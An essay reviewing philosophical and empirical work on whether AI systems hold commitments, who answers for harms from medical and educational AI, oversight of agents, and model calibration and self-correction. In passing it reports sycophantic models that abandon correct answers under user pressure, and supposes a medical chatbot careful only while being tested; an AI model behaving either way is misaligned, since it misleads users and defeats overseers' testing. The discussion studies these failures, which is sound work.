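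Fleig-Goldstein's own proposal is to look for commitments instead of mechanisms. He follows Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a person committed to a norm must be ready to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. A commitment is therefore more than a habit, or even a tendency to acquire one. For example, someone may be disposed to become a compulsive user of social media without thinking she ought to be.

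To detect commitments without reading minds, he relies on the idea of resource-rationality, which means doing as well as possible given one's limits. He defines it in words, but it goes easily into symbols. Suppose that C is the set of limits a system has, S(C) is the set of strategies open to systems with those limits, and V(s) measures how well a strategy s achieves some goal in some environment. The system is resource-rational if its actual strategy s satisfies

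V(s) = max{V(s′) : s′ ∈ S(C)}.

A limit can be any material fact that makes it harder for a system to do well, such as a small memory, low blood sugar or misleading text in a chatbot's conversation. Researchers could in principle keep finding limits until even very poor behaviour was the best available, so calling a system resource-rational doesn't show that it behaves well. The informative test is to change the limits and see whether the system still does as well as it can. For example, a chess program that can look five moves ahead may rely on a rule of thumb that works well at that depth. If an engineer lets it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps using that rule when the rule is no longer the best, it is no longer doing as well as it could.

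Meta-reflection is the capacity to pass this kind of test by changing strategy whenever a change in one's limits calls for it. The capacity is unbounded if it holds up under any change to those limits, and bounded if it holds up under only some. Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. He thinks that someone who gives up as soon as a goal gets slightly harder was never really committed to it, and that someone who keeps finding ways to pursue it under pressure, and does better when she gets the chance, has everything commitment requires.

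Commitments can be stronger or weaker. If B(x) is the set of limits under which x fails, then x has a stronger commitment than y when

B(x) ⊊ B(y),

which means that x fails only under limits that also defeat y, and y fails under others too. Suppose one vegan would eat meat only to avoid starving, while another would do so to avoid starving and also whenever a restaurant had nothing else. The first vegan is more committed. But if one would give way only at the restaurant and another only to avoid embarrassing a host, neither set contains the other and the definition doesn't rank them. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked.

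The same would be true of chatbots. One might stop warning about drug interactions when a conversation gets very long, and another when the user claims to be a nurse. No single score for "commitment to safety" could rank the two, and a hospital would need to know when each one fails.

The test can also distinguish weakness of will from a difference in principle. Two people might both eat meat on a desert island, one thinking this is wrong and the other thinking veganism makes an exception for survival. If a drug gave them both more willpower, only the one who thought it was wrong might stop.

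### Three plus three

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that some language models already have real but limited commitments. In his main example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, correctly answered that 3 + 3 is 6 but often apologised and agreed if the user then said it was 7. GPT-4, its successor, stuck to 6. Fleig-Goldstein treats the user's false correction as a limit that makes answering correctly harder. He concludes that GPT-4 gave up a general strategy of deferring to the user because truth mattered more here, and that it therefore has a bounded commitment to the norms of rationality.

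He gives little evidence for this. He cites a video from February 2023 for GPT-3's behaviour and nothing for the behaviour of GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following month. He doesn't report how often either model changed its answer or whether GPT-4 kept its answers on harder sums. Both models are also very old by 2026, so the example can illustrate his theory but is weak evidence about current systems.

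GPT-4's steady performance is also hard to interpret. By his own rule, it counts as meta-reflection only if the system had to do something different to keep it up. A student who does equally well on a test with less time has had to adapt, but changing the colour of the paper would require no adaptation. A pocket calculator gives 6 however much anyone argues with it, but this doesn't show a commitment to truth. GPT-4 may only have learned a firmer habit of answering easy sums correctly.

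Fleig-Goldstein has a partial reply, because he allows researchers to infer that a task has become harder when similar systems do worse at it, and GPT-3 did do worse. The calculator, by contrast, can't take in the false correction at all. But this still doesn't show that GPT-4 changed its strategy. A better experiment would test for sycophancy and stubbornness together by mixing false corrections with true ones, since a model that had merely learned to be stubborn would resist both.

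Fleig-Goldstein's example of failure is easier to interpret. People asked image generators for a room with no elephant and got one with an elephant. When they complained, the program would often apologise and produce another elephant. For Fleig-Goldstein, the failure is that the program can't correct the mistake even after users repeatedly point it out. He notes that newer models handle such requests better but still have similar problems.

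Someone might object that this theory attributes commitments to too many things. A stream that flows around a rock seems to be adapting to a limit. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, and adds that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it could keep working when unplugged and order its own bread. He thinks admitting such commitments is harmless because they are too weak to make anything responsible. That reply is consistent, but it means that finding a commitment in a language model doesn't establish much. We also have to know whether the commitment is strong enough, in the right respects, to make the model responsible.

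### Which failures to forgive

Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by the limits that cause them. A driver might miss a new speed limit for several reasons. If she had to watch another car that was overtaking dangerously, her mistake is excusable, meaning she did wrong but isn't to blame. If she was upset about work, it's forgivable. She deserves a ticket but is still a competent driver. If she missed it because she was drunk, and then did the same thing twice more, the failure undermines her competence and she should lose her licence.

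This is why he thinks no threshold of accuracy, bias or fairness is enough to hold an AI system responsible. We can't tell from a car's accidents per mile whether it failed for an excusable reason. AI systems also fail in ways for which people have no settled attitudes or established practices. We know roughly what to think of a driver who falls asleep, but not of an image classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a change to the picture that no human would notice.

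When we choose a program, strange errors seem to matter only because they predict more errors elsewhere, which better testing would reveal without considering forgiveness. But after a failure, we may also have to decide who deserves punishment, and a court couldn't do that from error rates alone. Two drivers with the same accident rate may deserve different treatment if one of them was drunk.

The sorting is less clear when Fleig-Goldstein says what separates the classes. He suggests that it depends mainly on whether the limit can change:

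- Excusable limits are those an agent can't reasonably improve, such as the lack of a perfect memory.
- Forgivable limits are those it can reasonably improve.
- Competence-undermining limits stop it from improving enough.

But a limit that an agent can't improve might be excusable, or it might undermine the agent's competence. To tell which, we need to know how well the task must be done, and knowing whether the agent can change doesn't tell us that. He admits that his test is only partial and that the lines may be matters of social convention. He also points out that standards vary with the role. For example, 99 per cent accuracy might be acceptable in a language model for some purposes, but not in a pocket calculator.

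It's also unclear whose ability to improve matters. Fleig-Goldstein sets training aside and considers what a model can do once people are using it. A model may accept a correction in one conversation and make the same mistake in the next, because the correction didn't change the model. Its developers might be able to retrain it within a month, but the improvement would then be their doing. On his test, such a lasting fault would seem to count against the model's competence even when the company could be forgiven for it.

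### The case against machine agency

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that language models don't have commitments. A commitment, he says, requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to take an action as one's own. When a thermometer gives the wrong temperature, it has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. He thinks a language model's outputs, however fluent, also mean something only to the people who use them.

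Keshet also denies that models choose what to write. A model often picks its next word partly at random, which is why the same question can get different answers. This randomness doesn't make the model the author of its answer. He says newer models that write out several lines of reasoning before they answer don't choose either. In his view, they select among these lines by likelihood, consistency or a score that someone else defined, and never recognise a reason as a reason.

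Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but his description of the mechanism doesn't show that nothing in it responds to reasons. A neuroscientist could describe a brain as cells firing, without mentioning reasons, and that wouldn't show that people lack them. Keshet allows that meaningful states may be physical, so he needs to explain why this particular physical process can't have them. He points out that models learn from text without experiencing the world. For models that also process images or sound, he cites studies from 2024 to 2026 in which the models relied too heavily on text, but these studies seem to show that the models' contact with the world is poor, not that they have none.

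His claim that developers use sampling only after training is also out of date. Developers now widely use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates sample answers during training and the developers' software rewards the better ones. This weakens an argument that depends on how models learn, though it doesn't prove that the model owns its answers.

A more modest version of the argument is that models respond to norms but don't own them. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, holds that a model which answers that Paris is the capital of France does take part in language, because people can draw conclusions from the answer and the model adjusts when someone corrects it. But owning a norm means treating one's claims as commitments that others can hold one to, and Leighton thinks that models don't do this. On this view, Brandom's parrot is a poor comparison, since nobody can correct a parrot's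 claim by talking to it. Sparrow and Flenady would still be right that a model can't testify.

The complaint that a model's revisions are only cosmetic is easier to check. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) took one short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments in Brandom's sense. He then pushed the model to use more morally loaded language and told it to suppose that research had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. This is one answer from one model, so it shows how someone might run such a test more than what models generally do.

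### Whether behaviour can settle the dispute

Researchers can largely observe whether a system has really revised a claim or only appeared to. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman on blood thinners that she can safely take ibuprofen, then apologises when a pharmacist points out that this raises her risk of bleeding. If it then includes ibuprofen in a plan for her back pain, its apology was empty in the same way as the toddler's announcement about the fire. If it takes the drug out of the plan, warns her about similar painkillers and resists a later user who wrongly insists that ibuprofen is safe for her, it has done what Brandom expects of someone who withdraws a claim.

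An apology alone is weak evidence that a system has commitments. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar point about the guilty look that dog owners think they recognise. Studies found that dogs show it when they expect a scolding, even if they've done nothing wrong. A language model has learned from vast numbers of human apologies, so it would probably produce convincing ones whether or not it had any commitments. Fleig-Goldstein also doubts that models can reliably tell an error that calls for an apology from a new point in a friendly discussion.

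But good behaviour wouldn't satisfy everyone. Sparrow and Flenady say that no amount of it could show that a machine really feels remorse. Keshet thinks that outward behaviour can never establish that a system's states mean anything to the system. Fleig-Goldstein, by contrast, says that if a system shows meta-reflection, it follows deductively that it has at least a limited commitment. He compares this to a memory test, where recalling enough items proves that someone has a certain memory capacity even if nobody knows how the brain stores them.

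Everyone agrees that recalling a list is using one's memory, but the comparison also assumes that persisting with a goal is being committed to it, which his critics deny. His deduction works only for people who already accept that meta-reflection is sufficient. Keshet could accept every result of the experiment and still say that the model had no commitments.

Fleig-Goldstein's best reply is that we judge other people by their behaviour too, and never see their commitments directly. His critics would then have to explain why the same evidence is good enough for a colleague but not for a language model. They can answer that we already know a colleague is the same kind of creature as us, so when she acts as we do, she probably has similar reasons. We have no such background knowledge about a language model. That is a reason to ask for much more evidence from the model, but it's hard to see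 why it should rule out all evidence in advance.

Fleig-Goldstein considers a system that recycles only to fool people into thinking it virtuous. He says that it has a real commitment to recycling, though one that serves a deeper commitment to deceive. That would do little to reassure a hospital whose medical chatbot was careful only while it was being tested. The tests would show that the chatbot was committed to being careful, but not that this commitment would end when the testing did. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that no set of tests can reveal the full extent of a commitment, and says that the same is true of people.

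Even a model that passed every test could be only partly accountable. A hospital could stop using it, but a model has no money to compensate an injured patient, and if Sparrow and Flenady are right about suffering, nobody could punish it either. The patient would still need a person or an organisation to put things right.

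## Which people answer for what the system does

When an AI system harms a patient, many people are involved, including the engineers who built it, the hospital that bought it and the doctor who used it. Some philosophers think that in some cases none of them is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) noted that people traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that they can't fairly do so when the machine learns, because neither can predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow, who later wrote *The Testimony Gap* with Flenady, raised a similar worry about autonomous weapons in 2007.

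The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody who makes, buys or uses a learning system has enough control over its outputs or can foresee them well enough.
3. The system can't be responsible in their place.
4. So when its output harms someone, nobody is responsible.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks a future system might falsify the third premise, but he doesn't claim that any current system does. The first premise needs an exception. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that ignorance and lack of control excuse a person only if they aren't that person's own fault. A hospital that never tested its program can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know the program was bad. The argument therefore covers only harms that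 happen even though everyone took reasonable care.

The second premise also needs narrowing. Matthias was writing about machines that go on learning while people use them, but Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021) said in *Responsibility beyond design* that nobody was then developing diagnostic devices of that kind. If a program stays fixed between updates, its developer can measure how often it misses cancers, say 3 in 100, and the hospital can know this rate before the first patient arrives, though neither can foresee which patients' cancers it will miss.

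Doctors already accept risks like this. Lang and colleagues give the example of a surgical dye that caused severe reactions in 1 to 3 per cent of patients in one study. Some philosophers conclude that there is no gap in responsibility. They say that if a program meets the accepted standard of care, a mistaken diagnosis is bad luck and nobody has done wrong. Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes the accepted standard is morally good enough. Even if missing 3 cancers in 100 is acceptable, the hospital still has to decide what it owes the three patients whose cancers were missed.

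### The deferential radiologist

Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects from an X-ray that a patient's tumour is malignant. A program, which is more accurate than he is, labels the tumour benign with high confidence. Without the program, he would have stuck to his own judgement. But he may have disagreed with the program several times before and been wrong, so he follows it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment starts too late.

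It is hard to blame him for believing the program, given its record and his. But he may be to blame for what he did next, because even if the program was probably right, there could still be a serious chance of cancer. Suppose the program was right in nine out of ten past disagreements like this one. Then one in ten of these patients would have cancer, and a biopsy might well be worthwhile for all of them.

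Lang and colleagues don't think the doctor gave in too quickly. They doubt that asking more doctors is a lasting solution, since other doctors may share the biases that misled the first. That is a reasonable worry about second opinions, but it doesn't apply to a biopsy, which is a test. Lang and colleagues also report that a Google program for reading mammograms did better than American radiologists on average, yet missed a cancer that all six radiologists in the test found. A doctor's suspicion can therefore be worth acting on even if the program is more accurate overall.

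Suppose the program's record was so good that no sensible doctor would have ordered a biopsy. The radiologist is then blameless. He can tell the family what he saw on the X-ray, how the program's record compared with his own and why he decided against a biopsy. He can't tell them why the program labelled this tumour benign, so he can answer for relying on the program but not for its diagnosis.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would hold the radiologist responsible anyway, because people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. If hospital staff used a program to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources, they would be as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. Lang and colleagues answer that those staff have already decided how to allocate the resources and are only handing over the work, whereas the radiologist was still working out what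 to believe. Lang and colleagues find it strange to give him all the blame for a joint decision merely because the program can't take any.

### Taking care earlier, and taking responsibility

People who can't control a particular output may still have controlled things that made a bad one more likely. The developer chose the training data, and the hospital chose which patients to use the program on. Sand and colleagues argue that radiologists also have a duty to know what data the program needs, to recognise an output that makes no sense, such as prostate cancer on a brain scan, and to check over time whether the program is getting worse. If the radiologist's department had ignored two years of rising error rates, it would be to blame.

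This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because precautions can't prevent every error, and some patients will be harmed even when everyone has done what they should.

Lang and colleagues think people should volunteer to take responsibility for those remaining harms. They divide the problem into four gaps and assign each to the people whose ordinary work is closest to it:

- Developers should try to anticipate where the program will go wrong.
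- Developers should also correct it after an error, so that the error doesn't recur.
- Hospitals and their staff should explain its recommendations to patients.
- Hospitals and their staff should make amends for harm, for example by apologising or covering a family's costs.

The radiologist would say that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry to have failed in his duty. Lang and colleagues think accepting responsibility would be especially praiseworthy, and refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy. They think so because everyone involved chose to use a program that nobody could fully explain, knowing that it would sometimes fail. But it is hard to see why we shouldn't blame a company or hospital that did that knowingly and then refused to help the people it harmed.

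A bigger difficulty is that Lang and colleagues' proposal works much better for the duty to make amends than for the duty to explain. They identify the gaps by asking which ordinary duties people can no longer fulfil once they use an opaque program. Volunteering for one of these duties doesn't make a doctor able to fulfil it. He can apologise, and the hospital can pay, but he still can't say why the program labelled the tumour benign.

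### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few, which he calls responsibility abundance. By responsibility he means answerability, not blame. He argues that people are answerable, even without being at fault, if they caused or helped cause a harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that type.

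His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, we would think him callous. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can say only that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it.

Shoemaker, who ties answerability to a person's judgement, denies that the driver is answerable. The driver had no chance to respond to the reason against driving on, because he couldn't have foreseen that the child would be there. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier chance to respond to the same reason by taking precautions, such as checking his brakes. This is a good reply, though it seems to show that the driver can be asked about his precautions more than that he must answer for the child's death.

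The radiologist meets both of Kiener's conditions, since he contributed to the delay and it is a radiologist's job to guard against missed cancers. The developer and the hospital meet them too. In Kiener's view, each must answer for the whole harm rather than a share of it. He imagines a self-driving car whose engineer, Carol, designed it to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. Its owner, Dan, has fitted efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up and skids. Neither Carol's software nor Dan's tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan each owe the victims an answer for all of it. If one contributed more, that person may have a stronger duty to answer.

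A family can't question every engineer, tester, manager and doctor, and picking one would be arbitrary. There is also a danger that nobody will come forward. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, compare this danger to the bystander effect, where each person in a crowd leaves helping to someone else. They see responsibility gaps as the result of institutions managing such situations badly.

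Kiener suggests that someone can solve the problem by volunteering. If a hospital declares that it will answer for the program, the family can fairly hold it responsible. It would be better still to settle this before anyone uses the program. Ferlito, Segers and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, also want people to share responsibility in advance. They draw on Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition in which a person is a person through other people. But they include governments, patients and the public among those who share responsibility. That may encourage everyone to help prevent harm, but a grieving family still needs to know whom to contact.

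The family might not be satisfied even with many well-organised answers. They could hear a dozen people say sincerely that they had done their best, and still receive no money and see nothing change. Kiener asks what blame would add once everyone answers properly, and he accepts that blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. His point about blame is reasonable, but the family may also need someone to compensate them for the harm.

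### The nearest person

In practice, people often blame whoever is easiest to find. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, an operator who had little control over an automated system can take the blame and protect the system and its makers. The radiologist is an obvious candidate because his name is on the report and the family has probably never heard of the engineers. Kiener would say that the radiologist owes the family an answer, not that he deserves blame, but an angry family may not make that distinction.

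At first sight, the same worry applies less to a teacher who signs off grades that a program has given to 150 essays, because she has much more control. She can read an essay and judge its argument for herself, while the radiologist couldn't tell from the X-ray which of them was right. If she had time to read the essays and signed without doing so, a pupil who got an unfair grade could reasonably blame her.

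But if the school gives her only one hour, she has 24 seconds for each essay, and her signature makes her look responsible for grades she had no real chance to check. Her signature is just as misleading if she isn't allowed to change a grade. In either case, the worry about the radiologist applies equally to her, and the pupil's complaint should go to whoever set the timetable or the rule. Lang and colleagues leave open whether their way of sharing responsibility works outside medicine, but suggest that it may work in organisations with clear structures, which most schools have.

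### Justifying the instructions

A system that acts many times an hour is even harder to check. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a program that answers a research leader's messages and declines meetings for her. If she approved every action, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only reviewed the overall pattern later, the program might already have caused harm.

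They propose that she write down in advance what they call a normative agenda, which sets out what the program is for, what it may not do, what it should consider, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then reads the records of what the program did and revises the agenda. For example, she might find that each decision to decline a meeting was reasonable, but that most of the declined meetings were with students who needed her supervision.

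If a student complains about a refusal, the supervisor doesn't have to show that she foresaw it. She has to justify her instructions to the system, given her duties. Blaming her is appropriate only if she can't show that the instructions were right or that they missed something she couldn't reasonably have anticipated. If her instructions were sound but the system didn't follow them, its provider has to answer for the failure.

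In the radiologist's case, this approach draws attention to the rule his department made, or should have made, long before the X-ray for handling disagreements between doctors and the program. Whoever wrote that rule should be able to defend it. Similarly, a teacher who sets up a tutoring program should be able to explain why it gives a hint rather than a full solution after two failed attempts.

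The proposal doesn't fit hospitals and schools perfectly. Baum and colleagues only consider cases where one person is in charge, and say their account would need more work where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. They also admit that written agendas and regular inspections can become a formality, with people filling in forms but not controlling anything. They think current agents probably don't allow the kind of oversight they describe and say that, if so, people should put off using such agents for high-risk work.

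### What each party would need

A developer that has to answer for a program's design needs to find out when the program was wrong. That means getting the biopsy result months later, matched to the scan and to the version of the program that analysed it. Without these records, the developer can't use errors to improve the program, as Lang and colleagues want, or tell a family whether the developer had seen the same failure before.

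The hospital or school answers for choosing the program and for setting the rules on how staff use it. The institution needs error rates for its own patients or pupils, a record of what staff saw and did, and a way to change the instructions or stop the program quickly. Baum and colleagues add that the records must be short and clear enough for the person in charge to read. A million automatically generated justifications would be useless to her, even if all were correct.

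The professional needs less information, but needs it before deciding. Sand and colleagues want radiologists to tell patients how uncertain a result is, and to remember that a program trained to find one disease can miss any other. So the output should come with an accurate error rate and a plain statement of what the program can't detect. It would also help to include something the radiologist can check against the scan, or the teacher against the essay. With this information, the radiologist could have told the family how often the program was wrong about tumours like this one. He would also need the time to check the result and the authority to order a biopsy anyway, which only his employer can give him.

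## Self-checking: knowing when an answer may be wrong

The program that misled the radiologist labelled the tumour benign with high confidence. If it had marked the case as doubtful, he would have had another reason to order the biopsy. He couldn't tell from the program's overall error rate whether this case was doubtful, because the rate was the same for every patient.

In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma argue that medical AI should display epistemic humility, which means acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge and telling others about them. They call this "arguably a normative requirement" in high-stakes medicine, not just an attractive feature. They don't think software can have virtues, but developers can build a program that shows how uncertain a prediction is and what data it depends on, or that alerts the doctor when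 it has no information about the patient's own experience.

Developers may have a duty to warn patients when a program's answer could be wrong, because patients usually can't tell for themselves. If a developer could have given a patient some warning and didn't bother, it exposed her to a risk she might have avoided. We would say the same of a laboratory that suspected it had contaminated a blood sample and sent out the result anyway, even if most of its results were right.

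The American philosopher Ernest Sosa offers a less practical reason for self-checking. He distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which is getting something right through a reliable ability, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a sound grasp of whether that ability can be trusted in the situation. In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), he considers a hunter who must choose her shots as well as aim them, and who may aim well but choose badly. A program that labels every scan, however blurred, is like a hunter who shoots at everything, because it doesn't check whether it can label that scan reliably.

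A defender of accuracy can agree with nearly all of this. Sosa's theory is itself a kind of reliabilism, and a program that withholds answers that are likely to be wrong will make fewer mistakes. People who care only about outcomes have less reason to resist self-checking than any other demand critics make of AI systems.

### Confidence and the decision to defer

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort n answers into M groups by confidence. For each group Bₘ, they compare the share of correct answers, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence, conf(Bₘ), and then take a weighted average of the gaps:

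ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Suppose a program gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 of them (75 per cent) right. It gives another 40 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 (60 per cent) right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A calibrated program may still be unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right about 80 scans in 100 and reports 80 per cent confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't show which 20 answers are wrong. Another program might report 99 per cent when it is right and 97 per cent when it is wrong. That program is badly overconfident, but someone who knew this pattern could find all its mistakes by checking the answers marked 97 per cent. A common measure of this ability is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random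 wrong one, counting ties as half. The first program would score 0.5, no better than guessing, and the second would score 1.

Calibration is often easy to repair. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models on medical exam questions and found expected calibration errors between 0.242 and 0.486. Rescaling the models' probabilities with a single number removed 82 to 93 per cent of that error. But rescaling doesn't change which answer a model picks, so it doesn't correct mistakes. The better model got 43.9 per cent of the English questions wrong. When it answered only the fifth it was most confident about, its error rate fell to 9.8 per cent.

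How confident should a system be before it answers? Let p be the probability that its answer is right, E the cost of an error and D the cost of deferring to someone else, and suppose that a right answer costs nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, and deferring costs D. The system should answer only if (1 − p)E < D, which is the same as

p > 1 − D/E.

If wrongly clearing a scan is 50 times as bad as asking a radiologist to look again, the program should clear it only when the probability that it is right to do so is above 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. If wrongly marking a practice exercise is 4 times as bad as passing it to the teacher, the probability that the mark is right need only be above 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. At a probability of 90 per cent in both cases, the program should therefore pass the scan to the radiologist but mark the exercise itself.

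The costs are hard to set. D includes any delay and the chance that the person who takes over will also get it wrong, so it is higher at midnight than at noon. A patient and a hospital manager may disagree about how many needless tests are worth one missed cancer, and training data cannot resolve that disagreement. The rule also assumes that p is calibrated. If a program reports 98 per cent confidence in answers that are right 90 per cent of the time, it will answer many questions that it should have passed to a person.

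Developers have had little incentive to build systems that defer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess can only help on such a test, just as it can only help a pupil who loses no marks for wrong answers. In a later version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blamed accuracy-based tests for rewarding unwarranted guesses. So a developer who aims only for a high accuracy score will tend to produce a system that guesses when it is unsure.

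The 2025 paper proposes putting the abstention rule into the test. The instructions would state a threshold t, and the model would get 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Guessing would then raise the expected score only if p, the model's chance of being right, is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A wrong answer then scores 4 points less than a right one, and "I don't know" scores 1 point less, which is the same four-to-one ratio as in the practice exercise.

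### One student among a thousand

Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, imagine a program that predicts which students will fail their final physics exam. They give these results for 1,000 students:

| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to fail | 30 | 50 |
| Predicted to pass | 20 | 900 |

The program classified 930 of the 1,000 students correctly, an accuracy of 93 per cent. But it found only 30 of the 50 students who failed (60 per cent), and only 30 of the 80 it flagged did fail (37.5 per cent). A program that predicted that everyone would pass would be 95 per cent accurate but would help nobody. Kieser and colleagues call the 60 per cent figure only slightly better than a coin toss. That is a little harsh, because a coin toss would also wrongly flag about 475 students who were going to pass, while the program wrongly flagged 50.

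Suppose the program flags a girl called Mia, and her teacher has to decide whether to send her to summer school. Mia's chance of failing could be higher or lower than the 37.5 per cent average for the 80 flagged students. For example, the 80 might consist of 20 students who each have a 90 per cent chance of failing and 60 who each have a 20 per cent chance. On average, 18 of the 20 and 12 of the 60 would fail, which gives the same total of 30. Mia could belong to either group, and her teacher can't tell which from the table.

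The same problem affects the students whom the program didn't flag. About 2.2 per cent of them failed, so their average chance of passing was 97.8 per cent. If overlooking a failing student is 50 times as bad as having a teacher check one, the school should check anyone whose chance of passing is below a threshold of 98 per cent. Going by the average alone, it should check all 920. But perhaps 800 of them had only a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, and the other 120 had a chance of about 13 per cent. A program that could tell these groups apart would let the school check only the 120, though about 4 of the other 800 would still fail.

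Kieser and colleagues conclude that developers should quantify the uncertainty of each prediction, and that teachers should look more closely at a student when the prediction is uncertain. This is good advice, but a probability for Mia describes how often students with records like hers fail. If her mother fell ill last week and the program has no record of it, even a perfectly calibrated estimate leaves out the most important fact about her, which her teacher may know.

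### Whether language models know when they are wrong

Psychologists call the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking metacognition. Liu, Gani and colleagues survey research on it in *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026), including Fleig-Goldstein's account of meta-reflection. They report that language models are generally weak to moderate at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Models are often overconfident, though underconfident on some tasks. In a few studies, models told right answers from wrong ones better than people did, for example when predicting American football results, but these experiments tended to be small, some with fewer than 50 examples.

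Models' confidence ratings also depend on how researchers ask for them. In one experiment described in the survey, models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and over 75 per cent of the ratings fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. A doctor who sees "95% confident" should therefore ask how often answers with that label have been right, since the label may reflect little more than how the model usually phrases its answers.

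Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was right 82.8 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 80.9 per cent, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.040. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right 49.8 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 98.7 per cent. The researchers then added notes warning that clinical details might be missing. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure. But the notes removed nothing from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed either, so good calibration did not require lower confidence.

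In their other, more worrying experiment, they replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picked an answer that had to be wrong, yet its average confidence across all the questions was still 69.1 per cent. GPT-4o, an older model, abstained more often, in 38.2 per cent of cases, but it was also wrong with high confidence more often, in 42.8 per cent of cases compared with 18.6 per cent for GPT-5.

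The test is slightly unfair, because a question can contain all the necessary information and lack only the right option. "None of these" would have been a better choice to offer. Still, a model that could produce the missing answer should have detected that no listed option matched it. GPT-5 was well calibrated on ordinary exam questions but not on questions with no right answer, and patients' questions are often more like the second kind. GPT-5 was the newest of the five models and is more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

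Some models' confidence does seem to affect whether they answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers and examined when it abstained. Over 1,000 trials, confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question did. Nobody had given GPT-4o a threshold, but it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. Under the abstention rule, that threshold is right if an error is a little over 4 times as bad as deferring. It would be about right for the practice exercise but much too low for the scan.

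### Whether they can correct themselves

A system that suspects a mistake could try to fix it instead of passing the question on. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by having five models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without outside feedback. The models improved most on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One model went from 35 to 65 per cent correct, and on average a second attempt removed about two-thirds of the errors. At most 2.1 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong.

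On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the models still improved overall, but they also changed many correct answers to wrong ones. The worst case was Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. It corrected 12.75 per cent of its answers but turned 13.25 per cent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

Whether a program can test its own answer probably matters more than any average. A tutoring program can check its solution to a quadratic equation by substituting the value of x back in. A program that has diagnosed cancer from a scan has no such test to run on its own, and examining the scan again may only replace one plausible reading with another.

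Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to find out whether models miss their own errors because they don't know better or because they don't look. He inserted the same mistake either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when the error is the user's).

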